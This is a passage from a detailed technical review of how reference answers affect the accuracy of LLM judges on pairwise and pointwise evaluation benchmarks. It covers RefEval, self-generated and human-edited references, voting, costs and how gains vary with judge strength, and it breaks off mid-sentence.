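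LLMBar-Base probably includes the same general rules as LLMBar-Ref, since the pointwise prompt that Shi and colleagues adapted from it includes them. However, they call LLMBar-Base the "vanilla" approach, which is Zeng's name for the prompt without the rules. If it did lack them, the rules would account for some of the 1.7-point difference between LLMBar-Base and LLMBar-Ref.

The rules can improve a judge's accuracy much more than the reference does. When Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge on the LLMBar pairs, adding the rules to a plain prompt raised its accuracy from 77.2% to 83.7%. Then adding a reference that GPT-4 had written itself raised it only to 85.2%. Anyone comparing just the plain prompt with the final one could wrongly attribute the whole 8-point gain to the reference, which added only 1.5 points.

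The size of a gain also depends on the strength of the baseline. Ref-Free has the best average of the three reference-free prompts in the table, but it scored 70.9% on MT-Bench, below both of the others. Some of the 5.4-point gain may therefore come from Ref-Free being a poor prompt for that set. A tougher baseline uses the best reference-free result on each of the five sets, with Prepair included. These results average 76.1%, which reduces RefEval's lead to 3.0 points. This is a harsh standard, because nobody would know in advance which prompt to use for which set. RefEval is still ahead, so careful wording alone is unlikely to explain its result.

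### Added rules, written reasoning and extra references

Shi and colleagues also tested several variants of their prompts. RefEval-Rules, which they describe as RefEval combined with LLMBar-style rules, scored 75.2%, almost 4 points below RefEval. In the template, however, the LLMBar rules replace most of RefEval's own criteria, including the instructions about checking facts against the reference and about content beyond it. The judge is told only that the reference "can help inform your judgment" and shows what success looks like. The lower score is therefore better evidence that RefEval's specific instructions help than that rules in general hurt.

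RefMatch-Rules-CoT has the judge write a brief explanation before its verdict, a technique known as chain of thought. It scored 76.2%, against 77.7% for RefMatch, but again this was not the only difference between the prompts, since the variant also lacks the rule against extra content. Chain of thought didn't help without a reference either, scoring 71.2%, about a point below LLMBar-Base. Zeng and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 80.2% when it had to write an explanation first.

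These results are about short explanations from chat models of 2023 and 2024 and shouldn't be extended to models trained to reason at length before they answer, such as o1-preview.

Two further prompts each contain three references. In one, the judge picks the answer more similar to all three together, and in the other, the one that best matches any single reference. Shi and colleagues report that these prompts averaged 76.2% and 74.8% on four of the five sets, excluding HREF, compared with 77.0% for RefMatch and 78.2% for RefEval, each with one reference. The benefit of seeing several good answers evidently didn't make up for the judge having more to compare. However, both three-reference prompts also ask for written reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

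The position of the reference may matter too. RefEval and RefMatch, the two most accurate prompts, show the reference before the candidate answers. The other four prompts in the table that contain a reference, including the two variants, show it after them, so each variant changed the position as well as the wording. Position could plausibly make a difference because these models process text from left to right. A reference that comes after the answers can affect the final comparison but not how the judge reads each answer.

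Showing the reference first can't be the only factor, though. The prompt that compares the answers with a set of three references also shows the references first, and its score was unremarkable. Moving the reference in RefEval to the end, with no other change, would be an easy way to test whether position matters.

### Scoring one answer at a time

Shi and colleagues also tested pointwise scoring, converting scores from 1 to 5 into preferences. The 11 judges averaged 67.8% accuracy with a prompt adapted from LLMBar-Base and 73.6% with a pointwise version of RefEval.

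The 5.8-point gain is comparable to the headline 6.8-point gain in the pairwise test because in both cases the criteria changed along with the reference. For example, the pointwise RefEval prompt includes an instruction to answer briefly without explanation, which the baseline prompt lacks. Shi and colleagues don't report a pointwise version of Ref-Free, so the pointwise test has no equivalent of the 5.4-point comparison.

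Shi and colleagues don't report how often the pairwise verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped, so it's unclear how much of the pairwise gain comes from weaker position bias. The pointwise test helps with this question. A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so position bias can't explain its improvement.

Ties might explain part of the gain in accuracy. Two answers will often get the same mark on a five-point scale, and Shi and colleagues don't say how they counted such pairs. Suppose a tie earns half a point. A judge that ties on 30% of pairs and is right on 80% of the others scores 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.71. If a reference leads it to spread its marks more widely, so that it ties on only 10% of pairs and is still right on 80% of the others, it scores 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77. Its accuracy rises by 6 points, although it is no better on the pairs where it chooses a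 winner. It is still more useful, because it can now separate some answers that it used to give the same mark.

Even with a reference, scoring answers one at a time was less accurate than comparing them in pairs (73.6% against 79.1%), though slightly more accurate than comparing pairs with LLMBar-Base and no reference (72.3%). Pointwise scoring may be a reasonable compromise for a developer who has references and many answers to grade, because it takes far fewer judgements.

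### Agreement between judges

The reference also made the judges agree more often. Across all 55 combinations of two judges from the 11, the two picked the same answer on an average of 76.6% of pairs with Ref-Free and 81.4% with RefEval. Shi and colleagues suggest that the reference reduces variation between judges by giving them "shared grounding".

A shared reference can also be wrong. Suppose GPT-4o had misread the instruction and written a note asking Sam to keep the music down after eleven instead of ten. RefEval would present this note to every judge as correct. If one candidate said ten and the other said eleven, the judges might all agree on the wrong one.

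The published averages show whether this happened on the whole. Let *a* be the average accuracy of the judges and *A* the average agreement between them. Two judges disagree on a share 1 − *A* of the pairs, and on each of those pairs exactly one of them is right. It follows that

both right = *a* − (1 − *A*)/2,

both wrong = 1 − *a* − (1 − *A*)/2.

With Ref-Free, accuracy *a* is 0.737 and agreement *A* is 0.766, so two judges were both right on about 62.0% of pairs and both wrong on 14.6%. With RefEval, they were both right on 69.8% and both wrong on 11.6%. These figures assume that Shi and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement on the same verdicts. If they did, agreement rose because the judges were both right more often, even though they were both wrong less often.

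Agreement between judges is a poor measure of how much a reference improves accuracy. On LLMBar-Adversarial, accuracy rose by 7.1 points but agreement by only 2.0. Without a reference, the judges had often agreed on the attractive but wrong answer. When the reference led both judges in a pair to change their verdicts, their accuracy rose but their agreement did not.

By the same calculation, when one judge was wrong, a second judge was also wrong about 55% of the time, with or without the reference. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been around 26% without the reference and 21% with it. A developer who gives the same reference to several of these judges and takes a majority vote should therefore expect many of the errors to remain.

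## Who writes the reference: the judge, another model or a person

In the main experiment, GPT-4o wrote the references for 11 weaker judges. A judge that is already among the strongest models has no stronger model to write its references, but it can answer the instruction itself before seeing the candidates and use that answer as the reference.

### References that the judge writes itself

Shi and colleagues tested references written by the judges themselves and by GPT-4o, using the plain LLMBar template, which has no instructions for using the reference. The 11 judges averaged 72.3% accuracy with no reference, 73.3% with their own references and 74.0% with GPT-4o's. Although GPT-4o is a much stronger model than the judges, its references raised accuracy with this template by only 0.7 points over the judges' own, and the 95% intervals of the three averages overlap.

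Large and small judges differ in a way the averages don't show. The table gives accuracy for the two largest judges, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, and for the six with at most 9 billion parameters.

| Prompt and writer of the reference | Two largest judges | Six smallest judges | All 11 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, no reference | 81.3% | 67.9% | 72.3% |
| LLMBar, judge's own reference | 82.9% | 68.5% | 73.3% |
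| LLMBar, judge's own criteria and reference | 83.6% | 70.0% | 74.6% |
| LLMBar, GPT-4o's reference | 82.6% | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| RefEval, GPT-4o's reference | 84.0% | 77.1% | 79.1% |

With the LLMBar template, GPT-4o's references worked no better for the two largest judges than references the judges wrote themselves. When these judges also wrote their own criteria, they came within 0.4 points of RefEval. The small judges gained little from their own references, and stayed 7 points behind RefEval even when they also wrote their own criteria. Shi and colleagues didn't test RefEval with references written by the open judges, so it's unclear how much of the 7-point gap comes from GPT-4o's better answers and how much from RefEval's instructions.

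They did run this test with GPT-4o as the judge, since it had already written the references. Its accuracy averaged 87.6% with RefEval and 86.8% with Ref-Free, the closest prompt without a reference. In the older prompts, GPT-4o's own references lowered its accuracy from 86.9% to 86.3% with the LLMBar template but raised it from 83.2% to 84.8% with the HREF prompt. With RefMatch, where it had to pick the candidate closer to its own answer, it scored only 84.6%. Self-generated references can strengthen a judge's preference for answers that resemble its own, and RefMatch makes that resemblance the basis for choosing.

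With RefEval, accuracy rose on some sets and fell on others, for a net gain of 0.8 points. GPT-4o went from 85.4% to 88.9% on LLMBar-Adversarial, a gain of about 11 pairs out of 319, and from 92.8% to 90.7% on HREF, a loss of about 7 pairs out of 355. Many of the attractive wrong answers in LLMBar-Adversarial respond to a slightly different instruction, and a judge that has just carried out the real instruction is probably less likely to choose them. The HREF tasks include free writing and rewriting, where the judge's own answer is one of many good ones, but under RefEval the judge is still instructed to discourage anything that goes beyond that answer.

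The fall on HREF may also be partly chance. No other prompt got GPT-4o above 91% on that set, so its 92.8% with the Ref-Free prompt may have been a lucky score. With the HREF prompt, the same references raised GPT-4o's accuracy on those pairs from 85.3% to 88.8%.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

A reference answer can help a judge that wrote it, even though it contains nothing the judge couldn't have worked out anyway. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, attribute this benefit to a weakness in ordinary judging. They had 11 judges, from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.1 405B, answer 100 questions from each of 21 tasks. The same judges then marked the answers of three other models, mostly weaker ones, as correct or incorrect. The judges were prompted to solve each question step by step before marking, but they still passed too many answers. On MMLU Pro, a collection of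 hard multiple-choice questions, the share of answers they passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

It is misleading to compare a judge's scores on questions it answered correctly with its scores on the rest. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on the questions it had answered correctly and 33% on the others. (F1 combines the share of passed answers that are right and the share of right answers that pass.) Other models tend to get the same questions wrong as the judge, so most of the answers it has to mark in the second group are wrong. A lenient judge does badly on wrong answers whether or not it answered the question correctly itself.

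Lin and colleagues removed this effect with a partial correlation. Let *G* be 1 if the judge answers a question correctly, *J* be 1 if it marks the other model's answer correctly, and *A* be 1 if that answer is right. The correlation between *G* and *J* with *A* held fixed is

*r*(*GJ*|*A*) = (*r*(*GJ*) − *r*(*GA*) × *r*(*JA*)) / √[(1 − *r*(*GA*)²)(1 − *r*(*JA*)²)],

where each *r* on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the variables. Across 11 judges and three representative datasets, the result was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. Judges often knew the right answer and passed a wrong one anyway.

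The remedy was to put the judge's own earlier answer into the prompt as a reference. The judge writes this answer before it sees the other model's work, so a plausible mistake in that work can't influence the reference. With the reference, the partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. The improvement was clearest for wrong answers to MMLU Pro questions that the judge had answered correctly. F1 scores on these ranged from 0.46 to 0.75 without the reference and from 0.78 to 0.97 with it.

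The drawback is that the judge's own mistakes now carry over into its marks. If its reference answer is wrong, it is likely to mark right answers as incorrect. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and passes another model's answer only if it matches the judge's. The other model is right on 60% of the questions, both among those 80 and among the remaining 20. The judge marks all 80 correctly. On the other 20, it fails all 12 right answers. It also fails the 8 wrong ones, as it should, except where both models made the same mistake, so at most 88 of its 100 marks are right. A judge that answers only 50 of the questions correctly gets at most 70 marks right and fails half of the right answers.

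Real judges are less rigid, because they are still prompted to solve the question afresh. Lin and colleagues still found the same pattern. Self-generated references improved grading when the judge's own answer was right and worsened it when that answer was wrong. They also found that, on MMLU Pro, these references beat ordinary judging only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions correctly, and they expect this threshold to vary between datasets. This fits the results in the table above, where the two largest judges gained 1.6 points from their own references and the six smallest gained 0.6.

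The study is less informative about open-ended tasks than its list of datasets suggests. The list includes conversations from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, but the judge used them only to grade another model's verdict on which of two chatbot answers is better. Its reference was its own verdict on the same pair. A judge that checks a verdict against its own will mostly be right when its own is right, which probably explains why some of the correlations on these sets exceed 0.9. No judge had to write a story or a letter and use it as a reference for grading others.

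### References from weaker and stronger models

If the judge's own answer isn't good enough, another model can write the reference, and it doesn't have to be a frontier model. Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's references with answers from two much weaker models, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) and Tulu-2-7B. They tested two judges with RefEval on four of the five sets, leaving out HREF.

| Writer of the reference | Llama-3.1-70B as judge | Qwen-2.5-7B as judge |
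|---|---|---|
| None (Ref-Free) | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 83.4% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 85.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 73.5% |

A model can evidently write useful references without being a good judge. In the main experiment, Mistral-Nemo was only 63.7% accurate as a reference-free judge, but its answers still improved the much larger Llama judge by 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 points for GPT-4o's answers. Writing a decent answer may be easier than noticing what one of two answers leaves out, such as the hour in a friendly note to Sam.

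Tulu's answers added only 0.2 points for Llama, which can't be distinguished from no gain because the 95% interval for a single judge is nearly 2 points either way. For Qwen, the results with the three writers' answers are within a point of one another, and the oldest and smallest writer came second. The table therefore doesn't show that the choice of writer matters for a small judge. Some of Qwen's gain of about 2 points may come from RefEval's instructions, which Ref-Free lacks.

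In one appendix, Shi and colleagues describe the Llama results more favourably, giving the reference-free baseline as 80.3%. With that baseline, Mistral-Nemo's references would have added 4.7 points and Tulu's 3.1. This is probably a slip, because 80.3% is Llama's score without a reference on LLMBar-Adversarial alone.

The 83.2% in the table is also hard to reconcile with other results. Over all five sets, the same judge reportedly scored 85.6% without a reference and 85.9% with one from GPT-4o. Both sets of averages can be right only if Llama scored about 95% on HREF without a reference, higher than GPT-4o ever did, and about 87% with one. The size of Llama's gain is therefore doubtful, but the comparison between the three writers is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

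Shi and colleagues also tested references from four other frontier models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. With each model's references, the 11 judges outperformed the reference-free baselines using both RefEval and RefMatch, so the gains in the main experiment were not specific to GPT-4o's style.

### Voting over several references

A developer with references from several models can have the judge compare the same two answers once with each reference and take the majority verdict. One reference for the note to Sam might mention sleeping children, and another might mention thin walls. If the judge wrongly treats the children as essential, the better answer loses only one vote.

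With RefEval, the average accuracy of the 11 judges rose from 81.4% with one reference to 81.8% with two and 82.2% with three, but only 82.3% with five. The increases are more informative than the levels, because the 81.4% is higher than the 79.1% that RefEval scored with GPT-4o's references, and Shi and colleagues don't explain why. A separate comparison on four sets found a similar increase, from 78.2% with GPT-4o's reference alone to 78.9% with voting.

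In the same comparison, voting raised the scores of two other prompts, RefMatch from 77.0% to 77.9% and RefMatch-Rules-CoT, the variant with a written explanation, from 76.5% to 77.9%. All three prompts did better with voting than the prompts that showed the judge three references at once.

Voting can correct only mistakes that depend on which reference the judge is given. If a judge picks the long, warm note with every reference, all five votes will be wrong. The small gains suggest that most remaining errors are of this kind, or that frontier models write such similar answers that a second reference adds little.

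### A reference made from the answer itself

All the references so far are fixed before the judge sees the candidates. In *RevisEval* (ICLR 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead have a language model revise the answer under evaluation, and the judge uses the improved version as the reference. They call this a response-adapted reference.

For answer B in the earlier example, the long note that leaves out the hour, the revision might read, "Hi Sam! You have great taste in music, but these walls are thin, so would you mind turning it down after ten?" The revision keeps B's tone and its remark about the walls, but it is one sentence long and names the hour, so comparing it with the original shows B's two real faults. The fixed reference about sleeping children also differs from B in these two ways, but it has other differences that don't matter.

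The method depends on the reviser noticing the faults. If the reviser overlooks the missing hour, the revised note will lack it too, and B will look almost perfect beside it. Pairwise comparison adds another problem, because a reference made from one candidate will resemble that candidate more than its rival. If each answer gets its own reference, the standard changes between answers, which loses the consistency a fixed reference may bring.

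### References written by people

HREF was an early test of human-written references for LLM judges, and three of its four judges agreed with people more often when given the references. Testing whether it mattered that humans wrote them would require comparing human-written and model-written references on the same pairs. Shi and colleagues could have done this with the HREF pairs, but they used GPT-4o's references there too.

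With HREF's own prompt, GPT-4o's references raised the average accuracy of the 11 open judges on the HREF pairs from 77.3% to 79.2%. Lyu and colleagues had found that human references gave gains of 1.6 to 3.2 points for the judges that improved. This comparison is weak evidence because the two studies used different judges and measures of agreement, but it doesn't suggest that human-written references help much more than model-written ones on everyday tasks.

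The case for human references is stronger where models lack the necessary knowledge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They built BFF-Bench, a set of 160 questions on topics such as deferred tax, adjustable-rate mortgages and share valuation, with answers by finance professionals. They combined it with questions from MT-Bench, and experts marked 1,200 model answers for correctness.

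The judges did well on questions they could answer themselves and struggled on the rest, and Krumdick and colleagues warn that high overall agreement with people can hide this. If a judge can answer four-fifths of the questions, and grades 95% of answers correctly on those but only 60% on the others, its overall score is still 88%. A reference can't help with the questions the judge can't answer if it comes from the judge itself or from another model that gets them wrong.

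This seems to contradict the weak correlation Lin and colleagues found between answering and judging. But their raw results also showed a large gap between questions the judge could and couldn't answer. The gap shrank once they accounted for how many of the answers being judged were wrong, and some of the gap on the finance questions may have the same cause. Still, both studies imply that a judge with a wrong reference will often reject right answers, which makes a correct reference valuable.

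Krumdick and colleagues therefore recommend giving the judge a correct, human-written reference. They found that a weak judge, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, given higher-quality references agreed with human annotators more closely than a strong judge, such as GPT-4o, given references written by a model. So for this kind of task, a developer may do better to spend money on the references than on a stronger judge.

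Shi and colleagues report very different results for the same two models. With GPT-4o's references, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 77.4% and GPT-4o scored 87.6%. This may be partly because the references were not human-written, but the tasks also differ. When a question about deferred tax has one right figure, a judge with the correct solution mainly has to check whether the answer matches it. A judge comparing two notes to Sam has to decide which of their differences from the reference matter, and a weak judge may do this badly however good the reference is. The finding about weak judges is therefore good evidence for factual questions but much poorer evidence for advice or creative writing.

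Experts can also be unsure whether an answer is correct. The labels released with *No Free Labels* include "Correct", "Incorrect" and "Not sure". One GPT-4o answer, from a conversation about the standard deviation of a two-stock portfolio, received one "Incorrect" and two "Not sure" labels. If professionals can be this uncertain about a textbook topic, a second expert should check a gold reference before a judge grades answers against it.

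### An experiment with 23 edited references

GPT-4o gained little from its own references, but better ones might still help a judge that strong. Shi and colleagues say that they do, and their abstract calls the better references "human-written". In the experiment behind this claim, however, a person edited a small number of GPT-4o's references for LLMBar-Adversarial and left the rest unchanged. The table shows the results with RefEval.

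| Judge | No reference | GPT-4o's references | After the edits | Gain from the edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 1.9 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 71.0% | 79.9% | 81.8% | 1.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 1.8 points |

One co-author revised 23 of the 319 references, which Shi and colleagues picked at random from the pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged with its own references. The editor worked from the instruction and GPT-4o's draft, without seeing the two candidate answers or the human label. This was sensible, since an editor who knew the winning answer might have made the reference resemble it.

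The other 296 references didn't change, so the judge's verdicts on those pairs shouldn't have changed either, and the whole gain must come from the 23. GPT-4o's gain of 1.6% is about five of the 319 pairs, so a better reference didn't change its verdict on most of the 23.

Even those five pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the scores on the selected pairs had little room to fall. Where GPT-4o had been wrong in both orders, its score was already zero, so a worse reference couldn't lower it. Some wrong verdicts are also close calls that any change to the prompt could reverse, and in this sample nearly every reversal counts as an improvement. If paraphrasing the reference reversed the verdict on one in five misjudged pairs, editing 23 references would add about 1.4 points without making any of them better.

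The experiment didn't edit any references for pairs that GPT-4o had judged correctly, though such edits could have lowered the score. A fairer test would edit references chosen at random from all 319. Another option would be to paraphrase the same 23 references without improving them, and check whether the real edits raised the score more.

The other three judges provide somewhat better evidence, because the sample wasn't based on their mistakes. They gained slightly more than GPT-4o, about six pairs each. But judges tend to share errors, so they had probably misjudged many of the 23 too. Llama-3.1-70B had the largest gain, rising from 79.9% to 83.9% with RefMatch, or about 13 pairs. That would be more than half of the edited references, which suggests that some of GPT-4o's drafts had real flaws. It makes sense that a flawed reference would most affect a judge that has to pick the answer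 closest to it.

GPT-4o's score before the edits is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues report 86.8% in this experiment but 88.9% in their full results, apparently for the same prompt, pairs and references. The score after the edits, 88.4%, is higher than the first figure but lower than the second. The two baselines differ by about seven pairs, which is more than the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

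### What each source costs

A self-generated reference is cheap because the judge writes only one extra answer per instruction and can reuse it for every candidate. References from another model can be nearly as cheap. Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for 60,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3.

Most of the work is in the judging. Building the training data meant comparing every pair among five candidate answers to each of 60,000 instructions, which took 600,000 comparisons. One reference per instruction served all ten comparisons. Voting over five references would raise the number of comparisons to 3 million and improve accuracy by less than a point. Making a separate reference from each answer, as *RevisEval* does, would require 300,000 revisions instead of 60,000 references.

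People are far more expensive. In the Rwandan study, having a clinician grade one answer cost $9.17. If an expert wrote references at the same price, 60,000 of them would cost about $550,000. The true cost would probably be higher, because writing a good answer usually takes longer than grading one. The labels for *No Free Labels* come with the time each one took. The median for 47 of them is 276, which is under five minutes if the unit is seconds. Few people could write and check a worked solution to a tax problem that quickly.

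Human references make more financial sense for a benchmark, because people write them once and the judge can reuse them to grade every later model. At $9.17 each, references for 160 questions would cost about $1,500. Grading 1,200 answers by hand at the same rate would cost about $11,000, and people would have to grade again for the next model.

A compromise is to have a model write all the references and pay people to correct the doubtful ones. Shi and colleagues found the doubtful references by comparing GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels, which a developer usually won't have for new data. A developer who uses voting can instead look for pairs where the judge's verdict changes with the reference. At least one reference for such a pair may be misleading, so an expert could check these pairs first. This would miss any mistake that all the reference writers share, so the expert should also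 check a random sample of the rest.

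## How the gain depends on the judge's capability

In the main experiment, GPT-4o's references and the instructions for using them raised the accuracy of one of the 11 judges by 9.5 points but did not raise another's. Shi and colleagues conclude that less capable judges benefit most. The table lists the judges by their accuracy with Ref-Free, the reference-free prompt closest to RefEval. Its last two columns compare RefEval with Ref-Free.

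| Judge | LLMBar-Base, no reference | Ref-Free, no reference | RefEval, GPT-4o's reference | Gain over Ref-Free | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | +0.3 | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% | +1.2 | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% | −0.9 | −5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8% | 80.8% | 85.7% | +4.9 | 26% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 82.3% | 80.1% | 84.9% | +4.8 | 24% |
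| GLM-4-9B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 79.5% | +2.2 | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.5% | 74.5% | 77.4% | +2.9 | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% | +5.2 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% | +7.6 | 27% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 65.6% | 63.7% | 73.2% | +9.5 | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% | +8.4 | 22% |
| Average | 72.0% | 75.8% | 80.0% | +4.2 | 17% |

The four weakest judges all gained more than 5 points. Among the five strongest, the two Gemma models gained almost 5 points each, while the other three gained little or nothing. The model family seems to matter too. The three Qwen models gained little at any size, and the two Gemma models gained about the same amount, although one is three times as large as the other.

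A judge's size was a poor predictor of its capability. Gemma-2-9B was 17 points more accurate than the larger Mistral-Nemo without a reference, and with one it came within 0.2 points of Llama-3.1-70B, which costs far more to run.

RefEval significantly improved on LLMBar-Base for every judge. Shi and colleagues say this of all the reference-free baselines, but it isn't true of Ref-Free. Their table doesn't mark Llama-3.1-70B's 0.3-point gain over Ref-Free as significant, and Qwen-2.5-14B scored lower with the reference than without it. The table marks Qwen's higher Ref-Free score as "significantly worse", which must be a mistake.

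Much of the apparent benefit of references for weak judges comes from a better prompt. Llama-3-8B, the paper's main example of a weak judge that benefits, improved by 17.4 points, from 60.1% with the older LLMBar prompt to 77.5% with RefEval. Switching from the LLMBar prompt to Ref-Free, which also uses no reference, accounts for 12.2 of those points, and adding the reference accounts for only 5.2. For Mistral-7B, the prompt change added 14.2 points and the reference added 8.4.

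The averages in the bottom row should match the main experiment's 73.7% and 79.1% but don't, and Shi and colleagues don't explain the difference. In their results by model size, the two largest judges gained 1.7 points and the six smallest gained 6.6, while the table above gives 0.8 and 5.2 for the same groups. Smaller models gained more in both versions, but the figure for any single judge could be off by a point or two.

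### Whether weak judges really gain more

Across the 11 judges, the correlation between the Ref-Free score and the gain is −0.87, where −1 would mean that the gain falls in a straight line as the score rises. This overstates the relationship somewhat, because the Ref-Free score is also used to calculate the gain. Suppose a judge is normally right 75% of the time but scores 70% with Ref-Free because that prompt happens to suit it badly. The judge will look weak, and any ordinary prompt will raise its score by 5 points, with or without a reference (an effect called regression to the mean).

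The choice of pairs can't explain much of the pattern, since each score is accurate to about 2 points and the judges span 24 points. A bigger concern is that a prompt may happen to suit some judges better than others, since Mistral-7B's scores with two reference-free prompts differ by 14 points.

A fairer check ranks the judges by scores from other prompts. With LLMBar-Base scores, the correlation with the gain weakens to −0.72. In *ReIFE*, Liu and colleagues provide a better yardstick, because they averaged each judge's accuracy over 15 prompts on four of the same five sets. Six judges appear in both studies:

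| Judge | Average over 15 prompts in *ReIFE* | Gain from Ref-Free to RefEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | +0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 78.6% | +1.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 68.1% | +2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | +7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.4% | +5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.2% | +8.4 |

Only the two small Llama models are out of order. Six judges is a small sample, but regression to the mean alone is unlikely to produce a pattern this regular.

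A ceiling effect could also produce this pattern, because a judge that is already right on 85% of pairs has less room to improve than one that is right on 61%. The share of errors removed accounts for this difference. By that measure, Gemma-2-9B benefited as much as Mistral-Nemo, although it started 17 points higher. The correlation between the share of errors removed and the Ref-Free score weakens to −0.62, and with only 11 judges its 95% interval runs from about −0.9 almost to zero. That interval is too narrow, because it treats the judges as independent when they come from five model families.

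The practical ceiling on judge accuracy is below 100% because the human labels are imperfect. On MT-Bench, where annotators agreed with each other 81% of the time, the two largest judges had already reached 81.1% without a reference.

| Set | Gain of the two largest judges | Gain of the six smallest judges |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | +0.5 | +3.9 |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | +5.7 | +7.5 |
| MT-Bench | −1.6 | +8.1 |
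| InstruSum | +2.5 | +2.6 |
| HREF | +1.4 | +10.6 |

Most of the difference in gain between small and large judges comes from MT-Bench and HREF. The two groups gained equally on InstruSum, and their gains differed by less than 2 points on LLMBar-Adversarial. The small judges' gain on MT-Bench is inflated because they did poorly there with Ref-Free. They scored 67.8% with Ref-Free but 74.0% with the HREF prompt, which also uses no reference. With RefEval they scored 75.9%, less than 2 points more than with the HREF prompt.

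Weaker judges seem to gain more from references, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than the headline example suggests. References may still help a strong judge, particularly if the task resembles LLMBar-Adversarial.

### Verdicts that depend on position

Weak judges also tend to have more position bias, which a reference could reduce. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares eight judges on LLMBar and reports a correlation of −0.957 between a judge's accuracy and how often its verdict changes when the answers swap places. Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts, while versions of the much stronger MiniMax model changed 12% to 15%. By the earlier formula, halving a 32% rate would add about 3 points of accuracy for a judge that is right on 70% of the pairs where its verdict doesn't change.

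But position bias alone would give a score of 50%, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% on LLMBar. If that is an average over both orders, the judge was right on only about 45% of the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders. LLMBar's attractive wrong answers probably misled it.

Mistral-7B's 47.0% with LLMBar-Base is stranger. In *ReIFE*, the same model averaged 59.8% with a basic prompt from LLMBar on four of the five sets. An average of 47.0% over all five would require a score below zero on HREF, the fifth set. The two studies must therefore have differed in the exact prompt, the settings or the way they counted unusable replies. A small model that ignores the required reply format can lose many points when its replies are counted as unusable, and a prompt that repeats the format more clearly would restore them. Ref-Free's 61.2% is closer to the *ReIFE* result and is probably a better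 estimate of what this judge can do.

Shi and colleagues also ran their pointwise test, which rules out position bias, on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The two models' average accuracy rose 1.7 points, from 80.0% to 81.7%, while that of the 11 open judges rose 5.8 points. The reference prompt removed about 18% of the open judges' errors and about 9% of the GPT models', so the stronger judges gained less even after allowing for their smaller room to improve.

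As with the open judges, some of the 1.7-point gain may come from the changed criteria. The GPT models gained most on HREF (79.9% to 83.9%) and LLMBar-Adversarial (84.0% to 87.1%), and lost a point on LLMBar-Natural. The HREF gain qualifies the pairwise result, in which GPT-4o did slightly worse on that set with its own references.

### The best prompt differs between judges

*ReIFE* is the largest study of how prompts and judges interact, although its judges are all from 2024 or earlier. Liu and colleagues combined 25 open models with 15 prompts, for a total of 375 evaluators. For each model, they measured the advantage of the best prompt over the basic LLMBar prompt. This advantage ranged from 2.5 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 9.4 for Mistral-7B, and it tended to be larger for models that did worse with the basic prompt (a rank correlation of −0.455).

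That correlation has the same weakness as the one above, because the basic score is part of both quantities. Picking the best of 14 alternatives after seeing the results also guarantees some apparent gain, even if the prompts differ only by chance. Some very weak models improved little. Gemma-2B, for example, scored 49.6% with the basic prompt and gained only 3.6 points with its best one. A judge may need a minimum of ability before it can use any help in the prompt.

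The best prompt also depended on the judge's capability. Prepair, the prompt that starts with each answer's faults, was clearly the best for the ten weakest models. The ten strongest did better when they first wrote their own criteria and reference answer. The rankings of all 15 prompts were still similar for the two groups, with a correlation of about 0.81, so a prompt that works poorly for weak judges rarely works very well for strong ones.

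One of the 15 prompts gave the judge a reference from GPT-4o without detailed instructions for using it. This raised average accuracy across 25 models by 1.5 points, from 66.2% to 67.7%. Shi and colleagues later found a similar gain of 1.7 points with the plain LLMBar template and 11 models, which makes the small benefit more credible. However, the two studies are not fully independent because they share several authors and most of their test pairs.

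Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone testing a prompt should use many judges of different strengths. This advice still applies to newer models. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), switching to a prompt variant labelled "Short" reduced GLM-5.3's errors from seven to none but raised GPT-5.6 Terra's from one to 15. A developer who had tested only GLM-5.3 would have adopted a prompt that made GPT-5.6 Terra worse.

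### A simple model of the gain

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the idea that a judge without a reference answer has to solve the task itself before it can grade another answer, and that its verdict is therefore only as good as its own solution. The idea is meant for questions with one right answer, where testers can measure the judge's competence by having it answer the questions.

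A rough extension of it shows why references might help weak judges more. It is an illustration with invented numbers and has not been fitted to data. Let

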